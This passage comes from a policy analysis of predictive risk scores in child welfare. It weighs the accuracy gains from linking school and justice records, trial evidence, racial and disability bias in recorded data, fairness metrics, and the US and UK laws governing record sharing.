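The first term counts correct flags and the second counts wrong ones. Solving for *t* gives about 1.46 for the weaker model and 1.49 for the stronger one.

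| AUC | Shift (*d*) | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 329 | 671 |
| 0.78 | 1.09 | 355 | 645 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 383 | 617 |
| 0.82 | 1.29 | 414 | 586 |

The added records raise the number of correct flags from about 355 to 383, so the model flags 28 more of the children who will enter care and 28 fewer of those who won't. Because the number of children flagged equals the number who enter care, precision and sensitivity are the same here, and both rise from 35.5% to 38.3%. Picking 1,000 children at random would give 100 correct flags, so most of the improvement over chance comes from the agency's own files.

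To get those 28, the agency must search school and justice records for all 10,000 children and the adults around them, or about 360 children for each extra correct flag. Supporters of linkage can fairly reply that 28 children matter, and that a state with 100,000 reported children would find 280 more every year. But not every extra flag would help a child, because screeners would have chosen to investigate some of the 28 anyway, and some investigations of the rest would change nothing.

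The gain may not be spread evenly along the ranking, as the example assumes. If the new records mainly help to separate low-risk children from very low-risk ones, the AUC rises but the list of 1,000 hardly changes. An agency should therefore ask how the number of correct flags changes at the cut-off it plans to use.

Gains of this size are also hard to measure. With 10,000 test cases like these, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.009, so two models tested on different groups of children could differ by 0.02 by chance. Testing both models on the same children greatly reduces this problem. Less accurate record matching at the hotline could also eliminate a small gain.

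Developers sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for other benefits. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) found that XGBoost outperformed LASSO on their Colorado data, but they chose LASSO because it was easier to run and interpret. Protecting families' privacy is presumably also a good enough reason to give up some accuracy.

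### Trials of scores in use

A better AUC does not guarantee that children end up safer, which is the outcome that matters most. Randomized trials can test directly whether children are safer by giving some screeners a score and withholding it from others.

The most encouraging result comes from Grimon and Mills, whose trial in the large Colorado county covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. When a family first appeared, a computer randomly decided whether screening teams could see its score, and the family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records.

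Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That fall was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the index's six components in advance but not the index itself. Another trial of the same size could easily produce a weaker result.

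Teams with the score seem to have chosen better whom to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think that a quick summary of the family's history freed the teams to concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed at home. If so, adding data to make the ranking slightly more accurate might not have helped much more. The teams also looked up criminal justice contact themselves, so it influenced decisions without being in the model.

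*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors receive the score. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later maltreatment referrals. The drop in referrals is promising but ambiguous, because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people might have reported.

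Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, ran an earlier trial of a similar tool. The tool's developers drew its 460 predictors from only two data systems, the state's child welfare files and its public benefits records.

| Type of predictor | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Public benefits | 218 |
| Child welfare history | 155 |
| Age and gender | 51 |
| People named in the current referral | 26 |
| Active court and child welfare cases | 10 |

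Five of the child welfare predictors concern earlier juvenile justice cases. There are no school records, and Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) confirm in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that the tool had no data on parents' criminal histories. Schools and police still supplied information through referrals, making nearly half of the county's total.

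Even with these limited sources, the scores were somewhat related to severe harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues looked at children in the wider Denver area who died or nearly died in incidents recorded in the child welfare files. In about 31% of those cases, the child had scored 19 or 20, the top tenth, on a referral more than 60 days earlier. Judging by the scores, the county also appeared to have room to improve, since before the tool its staff had investigated 46% of children with the lowest score and dismissed more than 40% of those with the highest.

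The trial began in February 2019. Staff decided half of the referrals with the score and half without it, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide*. Unlike the later Colorado trial, it randomized screening teams day by day, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups, which made the groups harder to compare. COVID-19 then disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter with the score and that there was some change in which referrals teams investigated, but that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what happened to the children afterward.

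Recordings of the county's screening meetings help explain why the effects were small. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts covering 207 referrals from soon after the launch. Only some of these referrals went to teams that were given the score, and those teams saw it after they had reached a preliminary decision. They welcomed scores that matched their decision, called middling ones useless, and found reasons to dismiss the rest. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

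The Douglas trial therefore doesn't show whether a tool needs school or justice records. The county built and ran one with no school records and very little justice data, and was still using such a tool in 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. But nobody has shown that the Douglas tool made children safer. The other Colorado trial is better evidence that a score based mainly on child protection history can help.

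Criminal records remained part of the decision in the Douglas trial. Before seeing any score, teams with and without the tool spent about three minutes reviewing each family's past, including the parents' court records. Some caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal history had raised the score, although the model never had access to it.

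## Unequal recording and unequal error rates

Unequal recording can distort a risk model in three ways, and fixing one does not fix the other two. First, a suspension or arrest record depends both on what someone did and on whether an official noticed and wrote it down. Officials notice some people's conduct more than others', so a model can give different scores to two families who behaved alike. Second, the outcome the model predicts can be skewed, because removing a child from home is also an official's decision. Third, families that rely on public services leave records that families paying for private ones do not.

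### The same conduct, suspended twice as often

Suppose 100 pupils in each of two groups misbehave in the same ways. Schools suspend half of them in group A and a quarter in group B, so the discipline records contain 50 suspended pupils from one group and 25 from the other. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 in each group later enter care, and that being suspended has nothing to do with which 20. A model that flags every suspended pupil would do this:

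| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaved | 100 | 100 |
| Suspended, so flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and later entered care | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged wrongly | 40 | 20 |
| Entered care but not flagged | 10 | 15 |

Precision is 20% in both groups, so an agency that checked only precision would find nothing wrong. But group A gets twice as many false alarms, while in group B the model misses more of the children who enter care. If schools also suspend group A for milder conduct, a suspension is weaker evidence of risk for a child in that group, and a model that gives every suspension the same weight will overstate that child's risk.

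Actual gaps in the United States are about this large. In 2017–18, the last pre-pandemic school year in the US Department of Education's civil rights survey, Black pupils made up 15% of public school enrollment and 38% of pupils given out-of-school suspensions. Pupils in special education made up 13% of enrollment and about 25% of those suspensions. Each group's share of the pupils schools referred to the police was also roughly twice its share of enrollment.

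Those figures don't show how much of the gap comes from differences in behavior. Two studies come close to holding behavior constant. In *Two Strikes* (2015), Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt showed US teachers a record of two minor offenses by one pupil and varied only the pupil's name. The name made little difference after the first offense, but after the second, teachers who had read a stereotypically Black name were more troubled and wanted harsher discipline. *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (Barrett, McEachin and colleagues, 2021) compared the suspensions pupils received after fights between one Black and one white pupil in Louisiana schools. The Black pupils got longer suspensions, but only by about one extra day for every 20 fights.

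A gap that small can't explain much of the national difference. The rest could come from which schools pupils attend, how they behave, or what staff choose to report. The Louisiana comparison includes only fights that staff reported, so it doesn't measure whether they report some pupils for incidents they would ignore in others.

Disability raises a different problem, because an accurate record may still mislead. If an autistic boy lashes out in a noisy classroom, the suspension records what he did, but it may reflect his need for a quieter room rather than how his parents care for him.

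### Removal as an official's decision

Most models predict removals or new reports, not injuries. If they predicted injuries, uneven discipline records would make the ranking worse, and a test against actual injuries could reveal it. Suppose caseworkers remove children from one group at a lower level of danger than other children. A model trained on those removals will give that group higher scores, and the scores will look accurate when tested against later removals, because those removals reflect the same lower threshold.

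In their Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that among families whose scores the screening teams could not see, Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with similar scores. For children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 percentage points. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some comparisons rest on as few as 23, so the true gap could be much smaller. Even a smaller gap would matter for any model built on the agency's files, because each extra investigation adds to a family's history and can raise its next score.

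The choice of target can make this better or worse. Custody disputes are one reason to doubt the repeat-referral model that Allegheny dropped. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis, 2023) gives another, which is that racial bias in the original calls led the model to over-represent Black children. A removal needs a judge's approval, so it is a firmer outcome than a phone call, although removals usually start with a call.

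In a New Zealand model, 69% of the children with the top 5% of scores were Māori, compared with 61% of the children known to have been maltreated by age two. This comparison can't show whether the model is biased, because a group with a higher base rate of maltreatment will be especially concentrated at the top of a ranking even if every score is correct. The 61% also counts only maltreatment that officials knew about, so the true share could be higher or lower. Another model would have referred a larger share of Māori children than staff did at the time, and its developers could not say why.

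A better check uses an outcome that child protection staff don't control. In Grimon and Mills's hospital data, higher scores were associated with more harm, and the pattern was similar across racial, ethnic and income groups. That is good evidence that the score measures something besides caseworkers' habits. The evidence is weakest for Black children, for whom the question is most pressing, because the data include so few of them.

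### Families who rely on public services

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, audited Allegheny's tool in 2023. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, the tool's mental health and addiction records come from public agencies, so they probably leave out families who use private care. If two fathers have the same depression, and one sees a private therapist while the other goes to a public clinic, the county has a record of only the second.

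The version that the ACLU audited used three predictors of this kind. Two were whether the child named as the victim, or the alleged perpetrator, had ever used these services, and the third was the number of days since a parent last used them. The auditors compared people whose data differed only in the entry about the alleged perpetrator. Those with a treatment history scored up to three points higher, though some scored the same. Three points can move a family from 15 to 18, a score at which the software defaults to "investigate". A parent who knew this might reasonably hesitate to ask for help.

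Benefit records have the same problem. In the county's data, 97% of referrals involving a Black household and 80% of other referrals included someone who had been eligible for public benefits. A record that nearly every family has can do little to pick out the few children in danger, but it still divides families by race and income. Benefit records can also be wrong. A tool in Colorado uses the state's benefits database, and the ACLU cites reports of systematic errors in that database going back decades.

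Public records also contain few of the things that protect children, such as the cultural connection and support from family and community that BOCSAR mentions. The care a grandmother gives the children every weekend does not appear in a police or benefits database, but her son's arrest does.

### Why equal precision gives unequal false alarms

Even with perfect records, a model can make more mistakes about one group than another. The usual measure is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of children without the outcome whom the model flags. It depends on the base rate *p* in this way:

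FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × sensitivity

The formula comes from counting correct and wrong flags. Among *N* children, the model correctly flags sensitivity × *p* × *N*. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* children without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

A model could have the same precision (0.5) and sensitivity (0.4) in two groups of 1,000 children each, with base rates of 26% and 5%. Equal precision and equal sensitivity across groups are both named fairness criteria, and Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis list several such criteria that could apply to child welfare.

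| Measure | Base rate 26% | Base rate 5% | Name for equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 208 of 1,000 (20.8%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | Statistical parity |
| Precision | 104 of 208 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | Predictive parity |
| Sensitivity | 104 of 260 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 104 of 740 (14.1%) | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | Predictive equality |

The model meets two of these standards and fails the other two. Children without the outcome are almost seven times as likely to be falsely flagged in the first group as in the second. Lowering the first group's false alarm rate to 2.1% while still correctly flagging 104 children would require raising the model's precision in that group from 50% to 87%.

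The same arithmetic lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones, and its makers replied that its precision was similar for both. Both claims were correct. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot have equal precision, sensitivity and false positive rates all at once, so someone has to choose which matters most. The formula also can't show whether the recorded base rates are accurate. If officials record the outcome more readily for one group, the 26% partly reflects their recording practices.

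### Aboriginal children in New South Wales

The base rates in the table come from BOCSAR's study, which predicted a first proven offense before 18. About 26% of Aboriginal young people had such an offense, compared with "approximately 5%" of others. The rate for others must be somewhat below 5%, since the average for everyone was 5.1%. If one child in 20 was Aboriginal, it would be about 4%.

At young ages, the models flagged 20–30% of Aboriginal children and under 1% of other children. Precision and AUC were similar for both groups. About half of the flags on Aboriginal children were wrong, so 10–15% of all Aboriginal children were wrongly flagged. BOCSAR's methods section defines the false positive rate in the usual way, but its results divide the wrong flags by the whole group, including those who did offend. Dividing by only the 74% of Aboriginal children who did not offend raises their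 rate to 14–20%.

Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in false alarms. When half of the flags were correct, the models flagged roughly 40–60% of the Aboriginal children who went on to offend, but at most about one in eight of the non-Aboriginal children who did. This difference in sensitivity made the gap wider than in the example above.

At every age up to six, and at ten, more than 99% of the flagged children were Aboriginal. But on the same assumption about the Aboriginal share of the population, roughly three-quarters of future offenders were not Aboriginal. A support program using this list would miss almost all of those non-Aboriginal children, and a police unit using it would watch almost only Aboriginal children.

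The models used Aboriginality directly as a predictor, and it raised the predicted chance of an offense by about nine percentage points on average at birth, age five and age ten. There was little other information about newborns. By age 15, suspensions had replaced Aboriginality among the top predictors. BOCSAR warns that suspension records may carry unconscious bias against Aboriginal pupils, so they may have reintroduced some of the same disadvantage, even though using them seems fairer because a suspension at least concerns something the pupil did.

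BOCSAR calls the disparities "clearly unacceptable" for uses such as bail decisions, but still sees a possible role for such models in offering support. That distinction is sensible as long as only the people offering support have access to the list.

### The Allegheny audit

For its audit, the ACLU had the county's training data for 2010–2014 and the weights of an updated version 2 that was in use in July 2021. It counted a household as Black if the county listed anyone on the referral as Black.

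| Someone on the referral had ever been | Black households | Other households |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |

"Ever" predictors like these never expire. A father who spent one night in jail at 19 is still flagged at 40, even if prosecutors dropped the charge. But the 65% figure probably overstates the share of households whose scores the jail predictor could change, because version 2 applied it only to the child being scored and to alleged perpetrators.

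The ACLU also retrained the model without some of its predictors, a test the county's evaluations had not included. Removing the juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and so did removing every "ever" predictor instead. Removing both sets along with the mental health and addiction records lowered it by less than 0.01. The retrained models kept the counts of recent months in jail, so nobody has yet measured the full contribution of the jail records.

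Removing the "ever" predictors narrowed the racial gap only slightly. Among referrals with five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without these predictors, the gap was 15.6 points, about a tenth smaller. The best argument for removing them is therefore that they add almost nothing to the tool's accuracy.

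The household score seems to matter more than the scores of individual children. When each child is scored separately, Black and other children are spread fairly evenly across most of the scale. But the screener sees only the highest score on the referral, and under that rule the tool would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Household size does not fully explain this gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

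The ordinary AUC for Black children can hide this problem because it compares them only with each other, whereas a hotline ranks children of all races together. The ACLU therefore also calculated an AUC that compares children across racial groups. By that measure, the tool performed significantly worse for Black people.

### The county's case that gaps narrowed

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) had earlier agreed with its ethics reviewers that passing over the most accurate way of predicting risk would be ethically questionable. This is a serious argument for using a model instead of unaided judgment, but it gives little reason to keep a predictor that adds 0.002 to the AUC.

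In its April 2024 research review, Allegheny County Department of Human Services argued from results instead, writing that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It cited three studies, with these reductions in the gap between Black and white children:

| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals | Hospital visits for injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 32% | 92% | 100% | – |
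| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 46% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Grimon and Mills (Colorado) | 50% | – | – | 56% |

Rittenhouse and colleagues provide the best evidence for Allegheny because they compared the change with trends in referrals that the tool could not affect. Among the highest-risk referrals, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The gap in removals after an investigation fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results are harder to attribute to the tool, because changes in county policy may also have affected them.

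The Colorado figures are less certain than the county's table suggests because they come from a 2022 version of the study. In the 2026 version, Grimon and Mills report that the gaps in harm shrank by 50–80%, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. A software error had made them appear highly significant in an earlier draft. The evidence for the change in investigations is stronger. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The researchers detected no rise in harm, but they could easily have missed one in such a small sample.

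A gap in investigation rates can also narrow without Black families gaining much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the first version of Allegheny's tool, found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children after the launch and rose slightly for white children. Among referrals the tool labeled mandatory, rates rose for both groups, and a little more for white children. Some of the narrowing therefore came from investigating more white families, which is an improvement if those children were in danger but otherwise only spreads the burden of investigation more evenly.

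Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They found that the Allegheny tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than workers did. The main result held when they repeated their analysis with updated data from the county.

The two findings are compatible because the county compares screeners before the tool with screeners using it, while Stapleton and colleagues compare screeners using it with the tool acting alone. The tool may have made screeners more even-handed about low-risk calls while they overrode some of its worst scores. Grimon and Mills similarly estimate that, in Colorado, following the scores automatically would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. If so, fairness depends on screeners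 continuing to override the tool, and a county that restricted overrides could lose the benefit.

None of this addresses the ACLU's narrower point, because a tool can improve on unaided screeners and still contain predictors that make it worse. No study has compared screeners' decisions using versions of the tool with and without jail and probation records to see which leaves the smaller gap.

### Dropping, expiring and separate cut-offs

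Dropping a source loses little accuracy when other records carry the same information, but for the same reason it may not change the scores much. Removing race has the same weakness, because other predictors, such as a postcode, can stand in for it, as Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis explain. One of the top eight predictors in BOCSAR's model at birth was the number of years the mother had spent in Aboriginal public housing, which would have stayed in the model if the Aboriginality column had been deleted. It makes more sense to leave race out of the score but keep it in the test data, because nobody can calculate error rates by race without it.

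A developer can set a time limit on records by replacing "ever in jail" with "in jail in the past three years", as version 2 already did for parents. The ACLU's retraining suggests that this would barely reduce accuracy, and old records would stop counting against people. It won't help a family in a heavily policed neighborhood, where recent records are uneven too.

**Separate cut-offs.** BOCSAR suggests comparing scores only within a group. In the earlier example, an agency could flag the top 4% of each group, or 40 of every 1,000 children. In the group with the higher base rate, it would then flag at most 40 of the 260 children with the outcome, down from 104. Whether this is fair depends on what follows a flag. If flagged families are offered a place in a good support program, at least 64 children who go on to have the outcome lose help they would have had. If flagged families are investigated,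 168 fewer families face an investigation, including at least 64 whose child went on to have the outcome. In the United States, a cut-off that varied by race would also invite a constitutional challenge.

Developers can also correct for bias while building the model, either by penalizing unequal errors during training or by altering the training data until the unexplained gap disappears. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis question the second approach for child welfare because it conflicts with European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Neither approach helps much if the target outcome is biased, since the errors being equalized are measured against that outcome. Choosing a better target, or at least checking the scores against hospital records, addresses that bias more directly.

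### Bias audits under the 2026 federal grants

In *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare*, Hall, Sage and colleagues (2023) examined 15 modeling studies and found that fewer than half considered ethics, equity or bias. They also found no agreed standard for dealing with these problems, so agencies have no standard audit to follow.

The new federal grants could have supplied one, but their rules on equity are mixed. To the extent the law and court orders permit, ACF bars recipients from using the money for diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities, including "DEI- or DEIA-related research". But it asks applicants to describe their experience with "ethical and equity considerations", including bias mitigation, and reviewers award points for this expertise. The grants' monitoring requirements do not mention error rates by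 race or disability.

On a fair reading, the ban does not cover calculating those error rates, because this tests accuracy and ACF's own notice says that risk assessment should support "accurate, bias-free" decisions. A cautious state lawyer might still disagree, because the notice does not say where validation ends and equity research begins. Because the ban covers accessibility too, agencies could become equally nervous about checking how a model treats disabled parents. Separate cut-offs by race are much more likely to be prohibited, since the notice also bars activities that discriminate by race.

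A recipient could ask ACF for written confirmation before budgeting for an audit. It could also pay for the audit with other funds, since the restriction applies to the grant money. The calculation takes little work once the test data exist, because it needs only the scores, the outcomes and a column for each group. An agency that skips it would see only the overall AUC, which in New South Wales was almost the same for Aboriginal children as for other children.

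## Which laws let agencies share these records

An agency's legal right to obtain a record depends on the kind of record, who holds it and what the agency wants it for. A model can pass a bias audit even if the agency had no right to obtain the records it uses. Few of the relevant laws mention statistical models, so lawyers have to apply rules written for a single child's case to software that scores thousands of families, and they can reasonably disagree about the result.

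### School records in the United States

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which includes nearly all public schools. It bars them from disclosing identifiable information from a pupil's education records, including attendance and discipline records, unless a parent consents in writing or an exception applies. Education records don't include what a teacher sees in class, so a teacher can call the child abuse hotline about a hungry child without anyone's permission.

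Congress added an exception for child welfare agencies to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) in the Uninterrupted Scholars Act of 2013. Foster children change schools often, and caseworkers had needed a parent's consent or a court order to get the children's school records. A school can now give the records to a caseworker who has the right to see the child's case plan, if the agency is legally responsible for the child's care and protection. The agency may pass them on only to people dealing with the child's education.

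An agency normally has that legal responsibility for a child in foster care, but not for a child who has just been reported to a hotline. The exception therefore gives the agency access to the records after a removal, when it no longer needs a score to predict one. The other exceptions that might help don't suit a hotline score any better.

| FERPA exception | Who can receive the records | For what purpose |
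| --- | --- | --- |
| Juvenile justice | Officials named in a state statute | Helping the justice system serve a pupil, usually before a court rules on the pupil's case |
| Studies | Organizations working for schools | Predictive tests, student aid or better instruction |
| Audit or evaluation | Representatives of education authorities | Evaluating education programs |
| Emergency | People who need the information to protect someone | Responding to a specific, significant threat |
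| Court order or subpoena | Whoever the order names | Whatever the order covers |

The words "predictive tests" most naturally mean exams such as college entrance tests, so they probably don't cover a child welfare risk model. The study must also be for the schools, under a written agreement, and the researchers must destroy the identifiable data when they no longer need them. The Allegheny County project that predicted absences and failed courses fits this exception much better than a project that predicts removals from the home.

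The emergency exception is also narrow, and a nightly data feed cannot meet its conditions. Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*, an analysis of a Florida sheriff's alleged breach of FERPA, sets out those conditions. The school must decide case by case and be able to explain what the threat is and why it is significant. It should disclose as little as possible, and it must record the threat and the recipients in the pupil's file.

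Another exception lets schools share records with "school officials", who can include outsiders doing a job for the school. A police officer stationed at a school can qualify, but the officer must be under the school's direct control and may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them. FERPA does not cover records that a school's own law enforcement unit creates and keeps for law enforcement. A school police report of a fight may therefore reach a child protection agency more easily than the record of the suspension that followed. An attendance record copied into a police file is still an education record, as Student Privacy Compass points out, so FERPA still covers it.

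Schools may release records without consent if they have removed everything that could reasonably identify a pupil. This helps researchers, but somebody has to match the names across agencies' records before they are removed.

Parents cannot sue a school for breaching FERPA, as the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). They can complain to the Department of Education, which can withhold the school's funding. If an outside body misuses school records, the department can bar it from receiving more of them for at least five years, which is a serious penalty for an agency that relies on school data.

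### Justice and child protection records in the United States

The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA) of 1974 requires states that receive its federal child protection grants to keep child abuse reports confidential and share them only with certain recipients. These include the people named in the report, government bodies that need the information to protect children, and courts that find it necessary to decide an issue. State legislatures can add other recipients by statute for a legitimate state purpose, so access depends largely on state law.

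When a child welfare agency sends a school district a list of names to match, it reveals which families somebody has reported. The agency needs legal authority for that disclosure as well as for the school records it gets back.

CAPTA also requires states to remove unsubstantiated and false cases from records that the public can see or that employers use for background checks. But agencies may keep unsubstantiated reports in their casework files for future risk and safety assessments. An unconfirmed allegation can therefore lawfully raise a family's risk score years later, unless state law is stricter.

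Adult criminal records are the easiest to obtain because convictions and court dockets are mostly public. The Adam Walsh Act of 2006 gives child protection agencies access to national crime databases, but only to investigate or respond to reports of abuse, neglect or exploitation. That covers a hotline call but apparently not a program that scores newborns nobody has reported.

Federal rules on state criminal history systems restrict the sharing of arrests without a conviction more tightly than the sharing of convictions. An agency outside the justice system generally needs a statute, an executive order or a similar legal authority to receive these arrest records. A separate rule lets researchers receive them under an agreement that limits their use to research, evaluation or statistics. So a developer might train a model on the records under a research agreement, but a child welfare hotline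 would need different authority to look up a particular father's arrests.

Juvenile court records have stronger protection, and the rules vary by state. In Pennsylvania, for example, an agency can see a child's juvenile court file if it has custody of the child under a court order, while others with a legitimate interest need the court's permission. Under this kind of rule, an agency can see the file of a foster teenager in its custody. If it is assessing a two-year-old whose father had a juvenile case at 15, it can't see the father's file on the same basis, because it never had custody of him.

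Sealing hides a record from most users and expungement usually destroys it, but neither is always complete. In California, a county child welfare agency can open some sealed juvenile records to choose a court-ordered placement or service, but must otherwise keep them confidential. That permission would not cover using the records to calculate a risk score for a hotline call. A copy in a data warehouse also remains available after a sealing order until somebody removes it, so an agency that uses such records needs regular updates from the courts.

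### From one child's case to every family

Permission to share records for one child's case usually depends on a fact about that child, such as a court order, a specific threat or the agency's legal custody. An agency cannot show this for every child in a database, so permission for one case rarely covers training a model, and it covers routine scoring even less often.

Sharing records to train a model is legally easier than sharing them to score incoming hotline calls, because developers can train a model without names. A school district could release de-identified records, or a state could authorize research on its child protection files, but neither permission covers scoring an incoming call.

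A state legislature can widen access to the state's child protection and juvenile court records, but it cannot waive the conditions FERPA attaches to federal money. Even with a technical link like North Carolina's, a caseworker needs consent or an exception that covers the pupil before opening that pupil's file.

### Lawful basis, necessity and purpose in the United Kingdom

The UK has no separate data protection statute for school records. They fall under the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, which requires any organization that uses personal information to have a "lawful basis". Consent is one of several, but a council will usually rely on a legal obligation or on "public task", which covers work that the law gives to public bodies.

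The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added another basis, "recognised legitimate interest", mainly for private and voluntary organizations. *Recognised legitimate interest*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains when an organization might use this basis to answer a public body's request. An organization that has a choice about disclosing the information may be able to rely on it, but if the law requires the disclosure, the basis is probably legal obligation. The ICO's *Public task disclosure request condition* adds that public bodies with a legal power to demand the information should use that power, which makes clear to the other organization that it has no choice.

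For all of these bases except consent, the use must be necessary, which means it must be a targeted and proportionate way to achieve the purpose, not just a useful one. Ablation tests are therefore legally relevant. Removing juvenile probation records from Allegheny's tool lowered its AUC by only 0.002, and a council with a similar result would struggle to show that it needed those records.

Under the separate test of purpose limitation, an organization that collected information for one purpose may reuse it only for a compatible one. The 2025 Act lists purposes that count as compatible, including safeguarding vulnerable people (children count as vulnerable) and answering a public body's request. The ICO's *Public task disclosure response compatibility condition* gives the example of an authority that asks an organization for information while investigating breaches of ethical standards.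 The organization can reuse information it collected for another purpose, but it still has to identify a lawful basis.

Information about health, ethnicity or criminal offenses, including alleged ones, needs a further justification. One such justification is protecting children from harm. It lets an organization use the information without consent if the person cannot give consent, if the organization cannot reasonably be expected to get it, or if asking for it would undermine the protection. To include a mother's health records in a routine score, an organization would have to show why one of these reasons applies.

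Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies when police use information for law enforcement. They must distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and victims from suspects where relevant. Separating victims from suspects could make a model less likely to treat a victim and an attacker alike, but only if the records still show the distinction after they are transferred to the council. Police can use the information for a purpose other than law enforcement only if the law authorizes it. Once a council receives the information for child protection, the ordinary UK GDPR rules apply.

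### England's duty to share

The *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026, according to Davison and Sinclair (2026), in *The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Its information-sharing duty applies in England to councils, the NHS, police, prisons, probation, youth justice services, schools and childcare providers, and to organizations that provide relevant services for them. An organization must share information about a child, or about someone connected to the child, if two conditions are met:

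- it considers the information relevant to safeguarding or promoting the child's welfare
- it considers that sharing may help the recipient do its own safeguarding or welfare work

The duty applies both when an organization is asked for information and when it volunteers it. It does not apply if the organization considers that sharing the information would harm the child more than withholding it.

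The government published the final guidance on the information sharing duty on September 10 (Department for Education, *Information sharing duty statutory guidance*, 2026). It took effect on September 30, according to Powell's *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force* (2026).

The threshold for sharing information under the duty is low. The Department for Education's June consultation draft, *Information Sharing Duty* (2026), gives the example of a 14-year-old who is tired, withdrawn and often absent from school, and whose family social workers have never dealt with. The child's doctor must tell the council about the parent's worsening mental health and drinking, even without the parent's consent or a suspicion of serious harm. The duty overrides confidentiality, but data protection law still applies, so the doctor should share only what is needed.

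The same draft describes a case in which a 12-year-old is hidden from a violent parent, and a practitioner is asked to upload the child's location to a system that many professionals can open. The practitioner shares the rest of the case but gives the location only to the few people who need it. An exact address is seldom necessary for a risk model, so the same reasoning would support keeping it out of the model's data.

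Safeguarding Network's *New Information Sharing Duty*, a September briefing for schools on the final guidance, expects schools to share concerns about attendance and behavior sooner. It reports that the guidance treats asking for consent as a "false choice" because the organization would have to share the information anyway.

The duty is harder to apply to a risk model than to a request about one child. The Act requires disclosure "if and only so far as" the organization considers that it may help. A school that sends every pupil's suspensions each night has made no judgment about any individual pupil. But the government evidently expects some regular data sharing. The Department for Education's *Information sharing to safeguard children and young people*, the web page for the final guidance, offers template agreements for both "strategic" and "operational" sharing. A council could argue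 that schools can decide in advance that suspensions are relevant for every child somebody has reported, but its case would be much weaker for children nobody has reported.

### The Supreme Court on Scotland's named persons

The UK Supreme Court has rejected a broad information-sharing scheme. In 2014 the Scottish Parliament voted to give nearly every child a "named person", usually a health visitor or a senior teacher, to look after the child's wellbeing. Public bodies would have had to give this person information likely to be relevant to the role. Opponents, including the Christian Institute, a religious charity, argued that the scheme breached the right to respect for private and family life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

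In *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate* (2016), the judges unanimously accepted that Scotland's named person scheme had a legitimate aim and that appointing a named person did not in itself breach Article 8. They objected to the information-sharing rules because people could not reliably tell from the Act, its guidance and data protection law what officials could share. The rules also lacked safeguards against disproportionate sharing, since officials did not have to seek consent or tell the family, even afterward. The Scottish government tried to revise the scheme, then abandoned it in 2019.

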